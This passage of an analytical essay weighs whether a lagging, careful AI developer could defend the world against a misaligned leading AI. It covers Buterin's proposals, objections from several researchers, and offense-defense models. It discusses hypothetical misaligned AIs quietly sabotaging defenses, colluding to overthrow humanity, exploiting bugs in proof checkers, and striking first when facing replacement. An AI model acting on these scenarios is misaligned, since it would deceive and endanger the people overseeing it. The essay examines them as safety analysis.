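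The third condition is that Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses. A persuasive AI might convince the public that protection was unnecessary and that anyone working on it was a criminal. Buterin wants a more fragmented internet and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links and rumors. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an AI only slightly less capable. He admits that getting everyone to adopt an assistant in time would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough if the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions did.

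On Buterin's account, a careful developer doesn't have to match the leader, but somebody trustworthy has to stay fairly close. He writes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. For this reason he considers it risky to be hostile to open-source AI or to race to build a single dominant AI, though he doesn't want to speed up the most advanced AI for its own sake.

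### Objections that assume a misaligned AI is ahead

Kokotajlo replied to the essay in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly rival AI could prepare for any particular attack, including a bioweapon. But he thought AI would be improving so quickly by then that a six-month lead was probably too big for the defenders to overcome. The stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed, or find a way to sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He doubted this would happen, because he expected the alignment tax to set a careful company back by more than three months.

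Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might progress, replied that six months seems fine because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover. If he is right, a world where only one lab solves alignment is much safer than Kokotajlo thinks, and governments have a reason not to merge all the labs into a single project.

Davidson's reply is most convincing for attacks that require robot armies and the factories to build them, and less so for hacking and persuasion, which need little new infrastructure. Slow construction also delays defenders. Installing filters in every building takes years, so the defender's lag plus its installation time must be shorter than the time the attacker needs. This favors protections that people can start installing now, before either side has the AI in question.

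Kokotajlo's second objection is that by then there may be no independent second-strongest AI. He imagines the leading AIs and their companies spending 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors. He thinks a world could cure cancer and still be unable to defend itself, because nearly all the new technology would come from OpenBrain's AIs or those of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. If those two reached a deal, they could shut out everyone else. This would also rule out a loyal personal assistant, because in the bad ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, and American leaders wouldn't trust an assistant that DeepCent had designed.

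He also thinks the three conditions can prevent a sudden massacre without preventing defeat. Even if nobody could hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones made in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that Buterin's first condition is meant to answer this, because a country with several independent security forces wouldn't have a single army for Consensus-1 to command. Finnveden doubted that police AIs could stand up to a national military, but he thought governments might buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that would be safe even if OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. But he predicted that it wouldn't, because this would slow it down against China, its leaders would already believe the AIs were aligned, and the AIs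 would be superhuman lobbyists.

The third objection concerns who builds the defenses. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, worried in a comment that a coalition including all the best AIs would withhold protective technology or build it badly. He thought Buterin's argument needs a much more multipolar world, and that more companies might not be enough to create one. Hundreds of companies would still train their AIs with similar methods and data, and researchers have already found that training on data from one AI can make another behave like it.

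Davidson asked whether the AIs could hold back without being detected. He suggested that OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. He thought OpenBrain was unlikely to go to this much trouble.

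Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people would like the company to accept rules that stop it from gathering unaccountable power. He thought it quite possible that none of the ten reforms outside experts would rank highest were under way, yet this hasn't convinced people in general that OpenAI is dangerous. Observers can always explain such a gap as an ordinary difference in priorities. In the same way, a misaligned AI could conspicuously fund many kinds of protective projects except those that would stop it. Finnveden objected that OpenBrain's staff have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. If the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses, he thought Davidson's test would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, since he had been imagining that the leaders trusted their AI and a few junior employees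 were suspicious.

Whether the AIs can get away with sabotage depends largely on how suspicious their owners are and how easily people can check the products. People can test an air filter by measuring the particles that get through. A vaccine designed by an AI is harder to check, because it might protect against every known disease but fail against the one pathogen its designer planned to release. Sabotage is also a risk only for defenses that people haven't built before the misaligned AIs take the lead, which is another reason to start early.

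Finnveden's own objection was that rivalry among AIs might not help people. If there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, he expected them to combine, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. This requires all of them to be ahead of any AI that people can trust, though none has to be far ahead of the others.

A commenter called GideonF questioned whether combining would be the AIs' best choice. With three misaligned AIs, one might prefer to help people defeat the other two in exchange for 80 percent of all future resources, rather than ally with them for a third. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Ruthenis added that if people asked the AI for tools to verify its promises, the tools would contain traps. The AI could even write a mathematical proof that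 exploited bugs in the software that checked it.

Davidson thought people might be better at making deals than the AIs. A single AI that sided with people could expose all the others. People can also make promises under laws they intend to keep, whereas AIs planning a takeover would be lying and breaking the law, so they would have little reason to trust one another. Revolutionary movements often turn on themselves for this reason. Finnveden agreed that people should try offering deals, but he thought it less than 50 percent likely that they would offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would make them safe. He also expected the AIs to arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, so that they wouldn't need to rely on promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals and that people might not.

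Both were guessing how AIs that don't exist yet would behave, and neither cited a case in which AIs had faced such a choice. A careful developer can draw the limited lesson that several competing AIs can't replace one that people have good reason to trust. Buterin's plan needs at least one such AI close to the frontier.

### Objections that hold even when nobody is ahead

The other objections would apply even if the defender's AI were as good as the attacker's. One, from the Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, is that AIs with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. People with equally good AI could also run many copies of it, but only if they trusted the copies.

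Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs* (2022) that powerful, well-meaning AIs would often fail to stop hostile ones because of imbalances between offense and defense, limited resources and people's unwillingness to trust the good AIs. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. He thinks the only workable options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing everyone from creating AGI, or defending the world with friendly AIs that don't accept correction from people. Like Wei Dai, he thinks that controls can make an AI a worse defender. If a company's AI has to wait for human approval before it reacts to an intrusion, the company is at some disadvantage even when its model is the best in the world.

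Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, objected in general to relying on defensive AI, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had neither shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in defenses against the next pandemic.

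Buterin had partly anticipated this. He agreed that many of his countermeasures may look unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, but he was describing a world with far more powerful technology. He also said that his arguments become more compelling the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agreed. More time would make defenses easier to build, but it would do much less to overcome people's reluctance to pay for them before a disaster, which is Yudkowsky's point. There are exceptions to that reluctance. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give software defenders a head start, but it already had the dangerous capability and could foresee the threat.

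The commenter Viliam suggested that an AI could increase people's reluctance to prepare. It could make preparing for disaster seem ridiculous, distract people with culture wars, and sell filters that stop every virus except its own. It could also list the people who did prepare and send drones to kill them. An attacker would need to be very capable to do all of this, but discouraging preparation would take little effort if most people are already unprepared. Viliam guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would take precautions.

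The forum analysis *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which Otto Barten and Sammy Martin published in July 2025, spells out the handicap of a defensive AI that must obey the law. Barten and Martin consider five legal forms that such an AI could take, each with its own limits:

- A security company has few legal options outside its clients' own servers.
- A police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own territory.
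- An army usually can't act against its own citizens, and it might start a war by acting abroad.
- A secret service has more freedom, but other countries may retaliate if they discover what it did.
- An AI that took over the functions of a state could do anything the constitution allowed, but people would first have to accept being governed by it.

Relaxing the law for defensive AI might help, but they warn that the new powers could be a threat in themselves.

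These limits mostly affect defenders who hunt attackers. A city can filter the air in its schools or replace insecure software in its waterworks without breaking any law. The law can still slow protection down when it requires people's consent. Barten and Martin mention vaccines that pass from person to person, which might spread as fast as an engineered pathogen. Governments would have to decide whether such a vaccine was legal, and the public would have to accept it, while the attacker could release the pathogen without anyone's permission.

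Even a defender without legal limits would face Barten and Martin's single domain theorem. They rate biology as strongly favoring offense today and cyberattacks as moderately favoring it. These ratings deserve little weight, since Barten and Martin call them speculative and AI helped write parts of the analysis, though Barten said about half of it involved no AI. The theorem's underlying point doesn't depend on the ratings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made it against the popular argument that if everyone had powerful AI, the good AIs would win because good people outnumber bad ones.

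Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a few rogue AIs could choose the form of attack that most favored the attacker. He thinks bioweapons are a prime candidate, because an attacker can develop them secretly and release them all at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Armies have rarely used them, mainly because a disease can spread back to the side that released it, but that would not deter an AI intent on eliminating humanity. This challenges Christiano's argument, because his 99 groups may have most of the resources and equally good AI but would still have to protect everything at once.

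Buterin's measures would make an airborne plague less attractive, so the attacker would look for another weapon. He acknowledges that they don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). He thinks neither could bring the sudden, complete victory in the scenario, and that it is easier to see how people would defend against them.

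An attacker may need only one success if it wants to steal something, but an AI that wants to rule or kill everyone has to succeed nearly everywhere. If it releases a plague and a dozen well-protected regions survive with their industries intact, it faces a war with people who now know what it is. This argument depends on the regions having different defenses, which is why Buterin's first condition matters so much. If they all buy their protection from one supplier, a single flaw or disloyal AI at that supplier could disable all of it.

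## Mathematical models of spending and timing

Davidson thought a careful developer could survive a six-month lag and Kokotajlo thought it probably couldn't, but neither worked out what would have to be true for his view to hold. Mathematical models can help by showing which quantities decide the outcome and whether a small change in one of them reverses it. They can't be used to determine how dangerous a lag is, because nobody has measured most of their inputs and modelers usually make up the numbers.

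### Contest success functions

Treating the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio assumes that it doesn't depend on how much the two sides invest. Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar, gave a typical definition, in which the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender that invests $1 million. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that this definition implies that $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million. That is often false. For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half of a border, so extending the wall along the whole border doubles its cost but far more than doubles its value.

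Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead from a contest success function, a formula that takes what each side invests and returns how well the attacker can expect to do:

expected success = F(A, D)

Success might mean square miles captured, zero-days acquired, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. A and D might be dollars or capabilities, such as the number of armored divisions on each side or the number of flaws each team can find in a month. The choice matters for a defender with worse AI because two sides can spend the same amount and still differ tenfold in what they can do, and a model based only on dollars would leave out that difference.

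With such a function, one can raise both investments in a fixed ratio and see which side benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe did this for ground invasions and for the search for software flaws, and in both cases found OD-scaling, in which growth in investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

### Ten points on a border

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a border, and the defender doesn't know which. Only so many troops can usefully fit at one point, because beyond that number they get in each other's way and make an easier target for artillery. Call that maximum one unit. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs a local advantage of k to 1 to break through. (An old military rule of thumb puts k at 3.) The defender's best plan is to spread its army evenly, and the attacker's is to pack as many points as it can to the maximum. If A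 and D are the sizes of the armies in units, and A is a whole number no larger than N, the force that gets through is

A × (1 − kD / N)

or zero if that is negative. Garfinkel and Dafoe's charts use ten points and a required advantage of 2 to 1. With equal armies, those values give the following results.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
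| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defender's line is thin everywhere, and the attacker can overwhelm one or two points. As both armies grow, the attacker can use its extra troops at more points, so more of them get through. But the attacker can send at most one unit to each point, so once the defender has half a unit everywhere, the attacker can't get the two-to-one advantage it needs.

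At that stage the size of the attacking army stops mattering. An attacker with ten units could fill every point on the border and still not get through a defending army of five. This is the model's most encouraging result for a weaker defender, but it applies to a defender with fewer troops, not worse ones. Better AI would probably change k, the required advantage. If smarter tactics lowered it from 2 to 1.5, the defending army of five would let a quarter of a unit through at each point attacked, and the defender would need about 6.7 units to close the border again. If k fell below 1, no number of defenders would be enough, because they too can fit only one unit at a point.

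The basic idea is much older than the model. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each mile of front, and that an attacker can easily find gaps in anything thinner. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and others published a far more complicated model, with several dozen parameters, that also predicts OD-scaling.

### Searching for the same flaws

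For software, suppose that a system contains N flaws, and that attacker and defender each search for them at random. A flaw becomes a zero-day if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. With effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to acquire

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. In a system with ten flaws, equal efforts of 1 give the attacker 0.9 zero-days on average. Efforts of 5 give it 2.5, efforts of 9 give it 0.9 again, and at 10 the defender has found everything.

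Two people who each find one flaw in a large program have probably found different ones, so early defensive work rarely blocks the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used this in 2005 to argue that looking for flaws to fix does little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this is true at low levels of effort, but if the number of flaws is finite, a persistent defender eventually leaves the attacker nothing to find.

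Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as an increase in both sides' investment. AI that finds flaws would therefore help attackers at first, then defenders once it could find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers add new ones. The attackers' early advantage might be smaller if everybody uses similar tools, because attackers and defenders are then more likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. For this reason, they call the short-term effect ambiguous.

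They are also careful about which changes the method can predict. In a shorter War on the Rocks article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish having more of an existing weapon from having a new one. They think the effects of greater numbers are fairly regular, while people learn to use and counter a new weapon partly by trial and error in real conflicts. They add that AI's greatest effect might come from a weapon nobody has foreseen. OD-scaling therefore doesn't address Kokotajlo's worry that a stronger AI would think of a strategy the defenders had missed.

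### When the pattern appears

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, four conditions are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- An attack fails along any route that the defender fully covers.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps, and the attacker can use them.
- The whole attack fails if it fails along every route, and achieves something if it succeeds along at least one.

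The second condition is the hardest to meet, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably fails it. Suppose a ship faces A missiles and fires D interceptors, spread evenly, and each interceptor has a probability P of hitting its missile. On average, A × (1 − P)^(D/A) missiles get past. If P is 80 percent, ten interceptors against ten missiles let two through, and a hundred against a hundred let twenty through, so growth in proportion on both sides helps the attacker. A nearly solid wall of interceptors around the ship would change this, but the interceptors would probably start to hit one another before they were that dense. Swarms of drones that can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn might manage it, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that far from certain.

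They leave both phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, and pathogen attacks for future work. These are two of the attacks that worry people most, and it isn't obvious what full coverage would mean for either. Nobody can list every lie that might fool an employee, though a government can count the buildings that lack air filters. So the model gives some reason to expect that software will eventually favor defenders, but much less reason to expect this where the targets are people.

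### An illustration with twenty flaws

Counting zero-days also understates the danger, because an attacker may need only one. Here is an invented example. A program has 20 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds each with probability d and fixes it at once. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For any single flaw, the probability of that is a(1 − d), so for the program as a whole the chance of a successful attack is

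1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^20

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 88% |
| 100% | 99% | 18% |

When the two sides are equal, this is an extreme form of OD-scaling. The program is fairly safe when the tools are weak, almost certain to be attacked successfully when they are moderately good, and fairly safe again when they are excellent.

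The late recovery depends more on the share of flaws the defender finds than on whether it matches the attacker. A defender who finds 90 percent faces an 85 percent chance of a break-in when the attacker also finds 90 percent, and 88 percent when the attacker finds 99 percent. A defender who finds 99 percent is about as safe against an attacker who finds every flaw as against an equal one. Against an attacker who finds every flaw, the defender has to find about 97 percent to have an even chance of avoiding a break-in. Late in the process, a defender can therefore hold off a stronger attacker, but only if its AI already finds nearly every flaw. Matching an attacker who finds 99 percent helps because the defender then finds 99 percent too.

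The illustration rests on three assumptions, and each hides a difficulty for a defender who is behind.

The model assumes a fixed number of flaws. If attacker and defender each find 99 percent of them, increasing the number from 20 to 200 raises the chance of a successful attack from 18 to 86 percent. Large programs have more flaws, and every update can add some. This supports Buterin's distinction between ordinary software and the critical code that keeps people alive, because critical code can be kept small.

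It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Suppose instead that all tools find flaws in the same order, from the easiest to the hardest. A defender level with the attacker is then completely safe, because it has already fixed whatever the attacker finds. A defender who is behind gains much less. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender finds the easiest 90 percent, 9 percent of the flaws are known only to the attacker, and its chance of having at least one unfixed flaw is still 85 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that similar tools help defenders therefore applies mostly to defenders who have kept up.

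The third assumption, instant patching, is the least realistic. If an organization's software supplier finds 99 percent of the flaws, but the organization has installed only nine out of ten fixes when the attacker arrives, its defender has in effect found 89 percent. An attacker who finds 99 percent then gets in about 90 percent of the time. The real patch gap is worse, because releasing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Trailing-edge organizations would be in this position even if the best defensive AI had checked their software.

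### Lag, attack time and defense time

None of these formulas includes time, so they can't show how long a defender can safely be behind. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model for that purpose, in a draft about whether the future will be unipolar or multipolar. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems developing one after the other. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when the system acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense. The leader then prepares to disable its rival permanently, while the second system, which they call the laggard, prepares a defense.

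Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack after

takeoff time + attack time

and the laggard, which starts later, has its defense ready after

lag + takeoff time + defense time.

An attack succeeds if it comes before the defense is ready. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels, so the leader wins if

attack time < lag + defense time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that this favors offense. A defender that can prepare exactly as fast as the attacker still loses, because it also has to make up the lag. The model also implies that a slow takeoff does not in itself help the laggard. Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters, since a lead of a few months becomes much more valuable if progress speeds up toward the end. The model leaves this effect out because success in it depends only on who finishes first, not on how much stronger one side is.

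### Where the 0.92 comes from

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't claim to know the attack time, the defense time or the lag, so they offer a way to turn guesses about them into a probability. The three can be ordered from longest to shortest in six ways. The leader is certain to win in the four orders where the attack time isn't the longest. In the other two, the result depends on whether the attack time exceeds the sum of the defense time and the lag.

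In their example, someone expects the lag to last months, attacks and defenses to take days, and defenses to take about half as long as attacks. That person might give the four orders probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 0.92, a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome, because the leader might also win in some of the remaining cases.

The number is the sum of four probabilities that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed to show how the method works, and other assumptions can give a very different result. In another of their examples, the lag averages 15, attack time 30 and defense time 3, with modest uncertainty about each, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3 percent. They provisionally think that defense time and lag are each fairly likely to be longer than attack time. Their evidence about defense time comes from work on cyberattacks, including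 Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that low investment favors offense. If software tools improve enough to reach the later stage of OD-scaling, that evidence will instead suggest that defense time is likely to be shorter than attack time.

### A six-month lag in worked months

The same inequality can test Davidson's claim that slow construction makes a six-month lag harmless. Suppose, again with invented times, that an attack and the defenses against it each take 24 months to prepare, and that the defenders' AI is six months behind. The attack is ready at month 24 and the defenses at month 30, so the defenders lose even though both sides built slowly.

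| Attack time | Defense time left | Lag | Defenses ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 6 months | Month 30 | The attack succeeds |
| 36 months | 24 months | 6 months | Month 30 | The defenses hold |
| 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | Month 18 | The defenses hold |

The longest lag that defenders can survive is the attack time minus the defense time. If the two times are equal, any lag is fatal, however slow the attack is. That includes both a six-month lag and the three-month lag that Kokotajlo would have found more hopeful.

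Defenders do benefit if their job takes less time than the attacker's. Suppose an attack always takes one and a half times as long to prepare as the defense against it. Defenders who need two months can then start one month after the attacker and still finish in time, and defenders who need two years can start a year after. Davidson's view is right under this condition, and he may well have had it in mind, but the condition needs a separate argument for each kind of attack.

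In the third case, half of the defensive work is already done at the start. Slightly more than a quarter would be enough, because the defenders would then need less than 18 months to finish. This is the clearest support in any of the models for building defenses early. Against an attack that takes a week, only defenses finished beforehand help.

In the model, an unfinished defense gives no protection. That may be about right for a wall, but air filters in half of a country's buildings would already slow an epidemic, and the attacker might have to spend longer preparing a more severe attack. Defenders with partial protection may therefore do better than the table suggests. But the leader may see the defenses going up and attack before its own preparations are complete.

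Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model suits a conflict between AI and humanity, since people have no takeoff and therefore no lag in their sense. They also built it around cyberattacks, where one success might permanently defeat a rival, but they expect overpowering humanity to be more like an ordinary war. The months apply most naturally to Buterin's case, in which people defend themselves with the second-strongest AI.

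### Changing the assumptions

The basic model has eight simplifying assumptions, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax four of them in detail. Several of these changes affect how far a careful developer can fall behind.

The two AIs may develop at different speeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the alignment tax could make an aligned system slightly less capable, and suggest giving each system its own takeoff, attack and defense times. Takeoff time then no longer cancels out when the two systems are compared. If safety work adds three months to the careful developer's takeoff and the developer also starts six months late, its effective lag is nine months. If the tax also slows its defensive work, it delays both takeoff and defense.

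Limits on computing power can slow both attack and defense. In one example, an attack takes 100 days and a defense takes 50 days plus a 51-day lag, so the attacker wins by a day. If scarce resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer but leave the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days and the defense is ready after 126. This gives some support to Buterin's proposal for a pause on AI hardware, but the benefit depends on defense already being quicker than attack. If each takes 24 months and the lag is six months, the defender is six months late with or without the slowdown. A pause would help more if it slowed the attacker's planning but left people free to install filters.

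The leader may also decide not to attack. If it values victory at 100, continued peace at 40, and a failed attack at 0, attacking makes sense when the chance of success is above 40 percent. If failure would bring severe retaliation, valued at −100, the threshold rises to 70 percent. If failure would leave the leader no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They suggest making failure worse for the AIs, for instance by giving them trade they would lose, and hiding information about each system's strength. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon places a low value on continued peace, so it would attack with a lower chance of success.

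Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. An AI that might be behind has reason to fear that a rival will attack first, so defense becomes more attractive. Adding more AIs makes a complete victory harder, because the leader has to beat each of them in time. However, this result also assumes that the AIs can't avoid fighting by making deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a laggard has no reason to make concessions to a leader that would still gain by attacking afterward. The assumption fails in Finnveden's scenario, where several misaligned AIs combine against people, and adding more of them would then give people no protection.

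Finally, the outcome may depend on relative strength as well as on who finishes first. Here they suggest borrowing from the economics of conflict, where a contest success function gives each side a probability of winning. If C1 and C2 are the amounts of computing power that the leader and the laggard spend on the conflict, one candidate is

C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where m says how decisive an advantage is. A leader with twice the computing power wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1, and 94 percent of the time if m is 4. Another candidate depends on the difference between the two amounts:

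1 / (1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

With k set at 0.1, a leader with 20 units against 10 wins 73 percent of the time, and one with 40 against 20 wins 88 percent. If a laggard stays at half the leader's strength as both grow, its odds stay the same under the first formula but fall steadily under the second. Nobody knows which formula fits AI better, and this uncertainty matters as much as the length of the lag, because a constant lag in a fast-growing field usually means a constant ratio and a growing difference.

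### Why the middle can be worst

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), which is not yet peer-reviewed, models two identical states that decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The states' welfare is highest when defense has a great advantage, lowest when neither side has much advantage, and somewhat higher again when offense has a great advantage. A shift toward defense can therefore leave states worse off, unlike in the models discussed so far, where more defensive strength was always better for defenders.

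On the left of the U, attacking is so hard that a few weapons are enough to deter it, and the states can spend their money on other things. As attacking gets easier, each state needs more arms to keep the peace, and eventually war becomes more attractive than paying for deterrence. Near the middle, an extra soldier makes the most difference to who wins, so both sides arm heavily and fight long wars. Where offense has a great advantage, striking first matters more than having a large army. The states then arm less, and wars end quickly, leaving the winner without a rival to arm against.

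The model also shows that states may attack even when defense has the advantage. Each state has resources of 1 in each period and spends a share s of them on arms. In peace the states divide a disputed prize g equally. The winner of a war gets the whole prize and the loser's territory, worth t, and never has to arm again, but it pays a cost c. The loser gets nothing. If r is the weight that states give to the next period compared with the present one, the payoffs imply that a surprise attack is worthwhile when its probability of success exceeds

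(r(1 − s) + g/2) / (g − c + r(1 + t))

With the made-up values s = 0.2, g = 0.4, c = 0.1 and r = 0.9, an attack needs a 56 percent chance of success to be worthwhile if the other state's territory is worth half of one's own. If the territory is worth as much as one's own, 44 percent is enough, so a state would attack although the odds favor the defender. Bressler and colleagues call this case "Rope-a-Dope," after Muhammad Ali's boxing tactic, because each side would most like the other to attack first. A high enough cost of war would deter even a state that is certain to win, but if the territory is worth as much as its own, that cost would have to exceed 1.28 in each period, more than the state's entire resources.

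This implies that a program like d/acc might make things worse by moving the balance only part of the way toward defense. If offense has a great advantage today, as Barten and Martin believe it does in biology, better protection could lead both sides to spend heavily and fight longer wars for a time. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, because states are still best off when defense has a great advantage and governments have often wrongly expected a quick victory.

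The right-hand side of the U is also little reassurance if the winner might be a misaligned AI. Welfare recovers there because one of the two states survives and is better off without a rival. If people are on the losing side, no later prosperity makes up for that loss for them. The model also assumes two equally strong states, so it doesn't cover how a weaker defender would fare at any point on the curve.

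### Defenses that attackers can't outgrow

In most of these models, each side's abilities stay fixed during the contest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by staff at the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lets both sides improve. It divides defensive spending into detection (noticing an attack and responding) and prevention (taking away the ability to do harm). A bank might prevent one kind of disaster by never giving its AI agents the credentials needed to make large payments.

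The model treats detection and prevention very differently as attackers improve. To detect attacks, a defender has to match the attacker's current level of skill, so it must keep restoring that ability. Some preventive measures also weaken, and the defender has to rebuild them as fast as the attacker improves. But if the defender removes a dangerous capability altogether, no attacker can use it, however strong its AI becomes. This is close to the exception for formally verified software, and it suggests that a careful developer with a lag should prefer defenses that remove capabilities.

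Nagaraj and Lee also ask how a defender should divide a fixed budget. They assume that detection reduces ordinary, reversible harm but pushes attackers toward irreversible attacks that nobody can detect in time. Let H be the reversible harm with no detection at all, S the budget, and q the strength of this push. Once the attacker's capability reaches

H × e^(2S) / (2 + q)

the defender does best to spend nothing on detection and everything on prevention. With H, S and q all equal to 1, the threshold is about 2.5. If detection pushes attackers harder, with q equal to 4, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

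The formula makes the conclusion look firmer than it is. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review can't stop an irreversible action, so their model favors prevention against such actions. They say that their numbers are only illustrative and that they have not yet fitted the model to real data. Prevention also has limits that matter more outside finance. A bank can withhold a credential from an AI agent, but people have to breathe, so some defenses in biology will always have to detect and respond.

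They are on firmer ground about defensive AIs that share a blind spot. If N monitoring systems make errors of equal size and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their combined error is

(1 − r) / N + r

times that of a single monitor. With independent errors, a hundred monitors reduce the variance by 99 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, they reduce it by only 69 percent, and no number of extra monitors can bring the reduction above 70 percent. A country that bought all of its defensive AI from one supplier would have this problem even if no attacker had tampered with it.

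In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a network where a break-in at one firm can spread to others, each firm protects itself only against harm it would suffer and ignores the harm it would pass on. The better connected a firm is, the further its spending falls short of what would be best for everyone. Persuading firms to cooperate wouldn't help, because each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a regulator has to set a minimum level of prevention or cut the links through which break-ins spread. In their simulation of 200 firms, the right minimums reduced expected harm by 39 percent.

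## What military history shows about offense and defense

Nobody has measured the offense-defense balance for AI, but political scientists have spent decades trying to measure it for ordinary wars. The closest historical parallel to a defender with worse AI is a state whose enemy had better weapons or used the same weapons more skillfully. Most of the scholars wanted to know whether war becomes more likely when attacking is easy, not how such states defended themselves, and they usually assumed that both sides were equally competent.

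### Why easy conquest might cause wars

The modern debate began with a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) describes as one of the most influential on international relations in 25 years. Jervis argued that defensive advantage weakens the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and its neighbors become less safe and arm too, even if nobody wants a war. Suppose a state adds 100 units of arms, and its neighbor needs only half as many to feel as safe as before. If each responds in that proportion, the additions run 100, 50, 25 and soon become negligible. If offense has the advantage and each state must add one and a half times what the other just added, they run 100, 150, 225 and keep growing. Defensive advantage also removes the reason to strike first, because a state loses little by waiting.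 Jervis thought that where the advantage is large enough, small states can hold off bigger ones.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, listed ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war, including greater rewards for aggression, larger gains from surprise attacks, more secrecy, less bargaining and faster arms races. Suppose a state with twice its rival's forces falls to half of them. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If they need only one and a half to one, the state could conquer its rival before the change, and its rival can conquer it afterward. This calculation is the best reason in the military literature for thinking that a defender can fall behind without being conquered, though Van Evera's ratios compare quantities of forces and leave out differences in skill.

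Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and reports that all three support it. He also found that leaders' beliefs about the balance mattered more than the balance itself. But his test is less independent than it looks, because he counts alliances and diplomacy as part of the balance. Fearon objected to this in Van Evera's earlier work, where much of the evidence for the nineteenth century was that Britain had opposed aggressors. If defense dominance includes the willingness of other states to step in to prevent a war, we should expect it to go with peace.

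### Can anyone measure the balance?

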